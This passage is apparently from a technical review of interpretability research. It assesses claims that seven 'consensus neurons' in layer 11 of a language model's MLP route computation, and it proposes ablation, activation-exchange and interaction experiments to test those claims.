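The seven neurons switch on and off together, and N2123 does the opposite, although none of them affects any other. Balogh gives a similar explanation at one point, attributing the exclusivity between N2123 and N2 to the directions of their weight vectors, which make them respond to opposite sides of a boundary in the input.

### Routing as a description

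Balogh often describes routing in more modest terms than the word "causal" suggests. He calls binary routing "a descriptive characterization of this emergent structure" and notes that the "fast path" through the layer isn't literally faster. He calls N2123 "diagnostic, not causal", and compares it to a display of the vote count in an election, which can be removed without changing who wins. In April, he adds that his pseudocode for the layer is not a literal causal program.

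On this reading, the routing claim is that the on/off states of a few neurons predict how large the layer's output will be and how much the model depends on it. The March results support that claim, which could be useful to someone who wants a quick way to tell where the layer matters.

Balogh makes stronger claims in other passages. He likens the layer to a mixture-of-experts model, where a small network called a gate chooses which of several MLPs will process each token. He thinks that similar routing happens inside a single MLP without an explicit gate, and that N2123 "activates the full nonlinear computation" where the default path is insufficient. But overriding N2123 doesn't send the token to a different MLP, as overriding a real gate does, because all the neurons in layer 11 process every token.

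He also proposes that the neurons' contributions approximately cancel at high consensus and stop cancelling when consensus breaks down. The output norms he reports can't show this, since the output could also be larger at 0/7 because the neurons are more active there. One can check without any ablation, by comparing the length of the sum with the sum of the lengths:

‖ Σ a_i w_i ‖ / Σ ‖ a_i w_i ‖

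The ratio is 1 if all the contributions point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. If the ratio is higher at 0/7 than at 7/7, reduced cancellation is part of the explanation. If it is the same at both levels, the neurons are simply contributing more at 0/7.

### What happened when Balogh removed neurons

Setting N2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every consensus level, including 0/7, where the neuron nearly always fires and the whole layer matters most. Forcing N2123 to fire on high-consensus tokens had no measurable effect either.

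In April, Balogh removed larger groups of neurons, chosen because they are active where N2123 is highly active. The last column below is calculated from his perplexities.

| Neurons set to zero | Number | Change in perplexity | 95% interval | Added loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core, including N2123 | 5 | +0.2% | +0.1% to +0.4% | 0.002 |
| Differentiators | 10 | +1.3% | +0.9% to +1.7% | 0.013 |
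| Specialists | 5 | −0.3% | −0.6% to −0.1% | −0.003 |
| All three groups | 20 | +2.1% | +1.6% to +2.5% | 0.020 |
| Whole layer (March) | 3,072 | +16.9% | Not given | 0.156 |

The 20 neurons matter more than you'd expect from their number. They make up 0.65% of the layer's neurons, but removing them adds about 13% as much loss as removing the whole layer. This comparison is rough, because the two loss increases come from different samples of text. Balogh gives no figure for removing 20 other neurons with similar activity, so it isn't clear how unusual the effect is. Most of the layer's effect on perplexity comes from the rest of the layer.

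None of the 20 is a consensus neuron. Neither paper reports removing the seven consensus neurons together, so the main claim about them has not been tested directly.

The nearest thing to a test of whether the neurons matter is an experiment on factual prompts. Dai and colleagues had proposed a way to find "knowledge neurons" by estimating how much each neuron affects the probability of a given answer. Balogh applied this method to layer 11 with 20 prompts and set the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt to zero. On average, 2.6 of those 20 were consensus neurons, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. Zeroing the neurons raised the probability of the correct answer for 17 of the 20 prompts, and the average change across all 20 was an increase of 8.0 percentage points.

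So at least some neurons in these sets make the correct answer less likely. On average, the sets contained 4.7 neurons from the three groups in the table and nearly 13 others, so the result can't be attributed to the consensus neurons. It also may not hold for ordinary text, since removing the 20 exception-handler neurons made predictions on Wikipedia worse.

### What a small effect can hide

The result for N2123 shows that the model doesn't depend heavily on that one neuron. It doesn't show that the neuron does nothing.

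The Core neurons may be redundant. Any two of them fire together at 91% or more of the tokens where either fires. Removing N2123 alone did not measurably change perplexity at any consensus level, but removing all five Core neurons raised it by 2.4% at low-consensus tokens. Either the other four account for nearly all of this effect, or the five overlap so much that removing any one has little effect. Removing each neuron in turn, and then each set of four, would help distinguish these explanations. Liu, who removed neurons one at a time from the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL, also warns that ablation can miss this kind of redundancy.

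No later layer can make up for a missing neuron in layer 11, but redundancy can still arise when the model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose two neurons each raise the true token's score by 1 relative to every other token, and the model gives that token a probability of 0.9.

| Neurons removed | Probability of the true token | Added loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.49 |

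Removing both does three times as much damage as removing one, so testing them separately would understate what they do together. The three groups in the April paper show a similar pattern. Removing them separately adds a total of 0.012 nats, while removing them together adds 0.020. Balogh gives no interval for this difference, but he could calculate one by resampling the same sequences.

A small average can also hide opposite effects. Removing the Core raised perplexity by 2.4% at low consensus and lowered it by 0.4% at high consensus, which left an overall rise of 0.2%. Balogh calls this a Simpson's paradox, but that term normally refers to a trend that reverses when groups are combined. Here the effects offset each other. He doesn't give the cutoff between low and high consensus, which anyone replicating the result would need.

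The result for N2123 can't come from cancellation between levels, because he checked each level separately. The neuron could still help at some tokens and hurt at others within the same level. The average absolute change in loss, which Stolfo and colleagues used for the entropy neurons, would show whether it does.

The effect of N2123 may also be real but too small to notice. If all 3,072 neurons contributed equally to the layer's 0.156 nats, each would account for about 0.00005 nats, or 0.005% of perplexity. A neuron could contribute almost 20 times that much and still fall below Balogh's 0.1%. At 0/7, where the layer matters more, it could contribute about eight times its equal share and still fall below 0.1%.

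### Necessity and specificity

Li and Subramani use two measures that would be useful for testing the seven neurons. The first measures whether a set of components is necessary for a task. They take the accuracy lost by removing the set, subtract the accuracy lost by removing a random set of the same size and type, and divide by the original accuracy. The second measures specificity by comparing the damage from removing a task's own set with the average damage from removing the sets found for other tasks.

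Sets of attention heads and whole MLP layers were necessary for most tasks but barely specific to them. Removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. For sets of individual MLP neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A second method of choosing the sets gave differences of 5.4 points for heads and layers and 26.8 points for neurons.

Whole MLP layers made up much of the overlap between tasks. In one Llama model, they were 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks. Removing such a layer can badly damage the model's performance without revealing much about what any particular neuron in it does.

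The neuron sets had a different weakness, which was that the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons in a typical example. Seven neurons that look important on average could similarly matter little at most tokens.

We can adapt both measures to token groups. Let D(S, k) be the average increase in loss at consensus level k from removing a set of neurons S. Let C be the seven consensus neurons and R a matched set of seven other neurons.

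necessity at level k = D(C, k) − average of D(R, k)

specificity = [D(C, 7) − D(C, 0)] − average of [D(R, 7) − D(R, 0)]

The averages here are over many matched sets. A positive specificity would mean that the consensus neurons matter more at 7/7 than at 0/7, and that this difference is larger than it is for comparable neurons.

### Removing or keeping the seven

Setting the seven neurons to zero would probably increase perplexity most at 7/7, where they all fire. At 0/7 they are already nearly silent, so setting them to zero changes little. Setting them to their average activations would activate them at 0/7, which would test whether their silence there matters.

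The neurons in each matched set should have output vectors about as closely aligned as those of the consensus neurons, as well as similar firing rates and output vector lengths. Six of the seven consensus neurons have output vectors that point in broadly similar directions (cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.73), while the seventh, N2600, is nearly perpendicular to the rest. Seven contributions of length 1 at these angles would add up to a vector about 5 long, compared with 2.6 if they were mutually perpendicular. Removing the consensus neurons could therefore do more damage than removing a random set just because their outputs reinforce one another. The neurons in each matched set should also tend to fire at the same tokens as one another, because removing neurons that fire together concentrates the damage.

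The reverse experiment keeps the seven and sets the other 3,065 neurons to zero. With b_out left in place throughout, the share of the neurons' benefit that the seven restore is

(L_none − L_seven) / (L_none − L_intact)

where L_none is the mean loss with every neuron at zero and L_seven the mean loss with only the seven active. At 0/7 this will be close to zero whatever the neurons are for, because they are nearly silent. The result at 7/7 is the informative one.

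All of these experiments can use r_t and the activations saved from a single run of the model. For each new set of neurons, we then only need to compute a new sum and apply the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix.

### Exchanging activations between tokens

An exchange changes a token's consensus level without changing r_t or the other neurons. Take a token t at 7/7 and a token s at 0/7, and give t the seven activations from s:

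new output at t = m_t + Σ (a_i(s) − a_i(t)) w_i

where the sum runs over the seven neurons. Doing the same in the other direction makes them fire at s.

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compares exchanging the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers between prompts with setting them to zero, in GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one GPT-2 Small example, the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". Replacing the first MLP layer's output at the last position with its output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from first to 95th in the model's ranking.

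On their factual prompts, zero ablation ranked this MLP layer ninth of 24 components, while exchange ranked it first. Wrong information did more harm than no information, so zero ablation alone would have underestimated what the layer carries. In late MLP layers this difference was small or reversed, so exchange won't necessarily reveal more than zero ablation at layer 11.

The choice of donor prompt also helped show what the first MLP layer carries. Guo and colleagues measured the average squared change in the model's preference for the correct answer, relative to how much that preference normally varies. This was 0.214 when the donor differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when it shared the subject, and 0.081 when it shared the relation, such as being a citizen of somewhere. They conclude that the layer mostly carries information about the relation at that position.

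For the consensus neurons, the equivalent test compares exchanging activations between tokens at the same level with exchanging them between tokens at different levels. Two 7/7 tokens can have quite different activations even though all seven neurons fire at both. If exchanging activations between them raises perplexity as much as exchanging them with a 0/7 token, then whether the neurons are on or off has no special importance.

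Swapping activations between tokens also creates combinations that rarely occur in real text, such as all seven consensus neurons firing while N2123 is highly active. Swapping the activations of matched neurons between the same tokens would show how much damage comes from unusual combinations in general.

### Testing the claim about routing

The experiments so far could show that the seven neurons affect predictions. Routing is a stronger claim, because it means that their state determines whether the rest of the layer is useful. Testing it requires changing two things at the same tokens, namely the state of the seven and the presence of the other 3,065 neurons' output. With L for the mean loss,

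routing effect = [L(silent, removed) − L(silent, present)] − [L(firing, removed) − L(firing, present)]

where the first word in each bracket describes the seven and the second describes the others' output. This is an interaction in VanderWeele's sense. If the state of the seven accounted for the whole difference between 0/7 and 7/7, the routing effect would be about 0.26 nats (0.360 − 0.096).

The actual value is probably much smaller. The seven can't change the other activations, so the final LayerNorm and softmax are the only way they can affect how useful the others' output is.

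| Experiment | Result | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the seven to zero | More damage than matched sets | The model relies on these neurons where they fire |
| Set the seven to zero | No more damage than matched sets | They are ordinary contributors, or others duplicate them |
| Keep only the seven | Much of the benefit returns at 7/7 | They do much of the layer's useful work there |
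| Keep only the seven | Little of the benefit returns at 7/7 | Other neurons are needed for most of that work |
| Exchange activations | More damage across levels than within them | Switching the neurons on or off affects predictions |
| Exchange activations | Equal damage across and within levels | On or off matters no more than other differences in activation |
| Change the seven and the others | Routing effect near 0.26 nats | The seven could account for most of the gradient |
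| Change the seven and the others | Routing effect near zero | The consensus level mainly reflects something else in r_t |

If the last result in the table is right, the cause of the gradient lies earlier in the network. An experimenter could then ablate the attention heads and MLP layers before layer 11's MLP, one at a time, and record which ones move tokens from one consensus level to another. Those components would be the best candidates for what makes the consensus neurons become inactive together.
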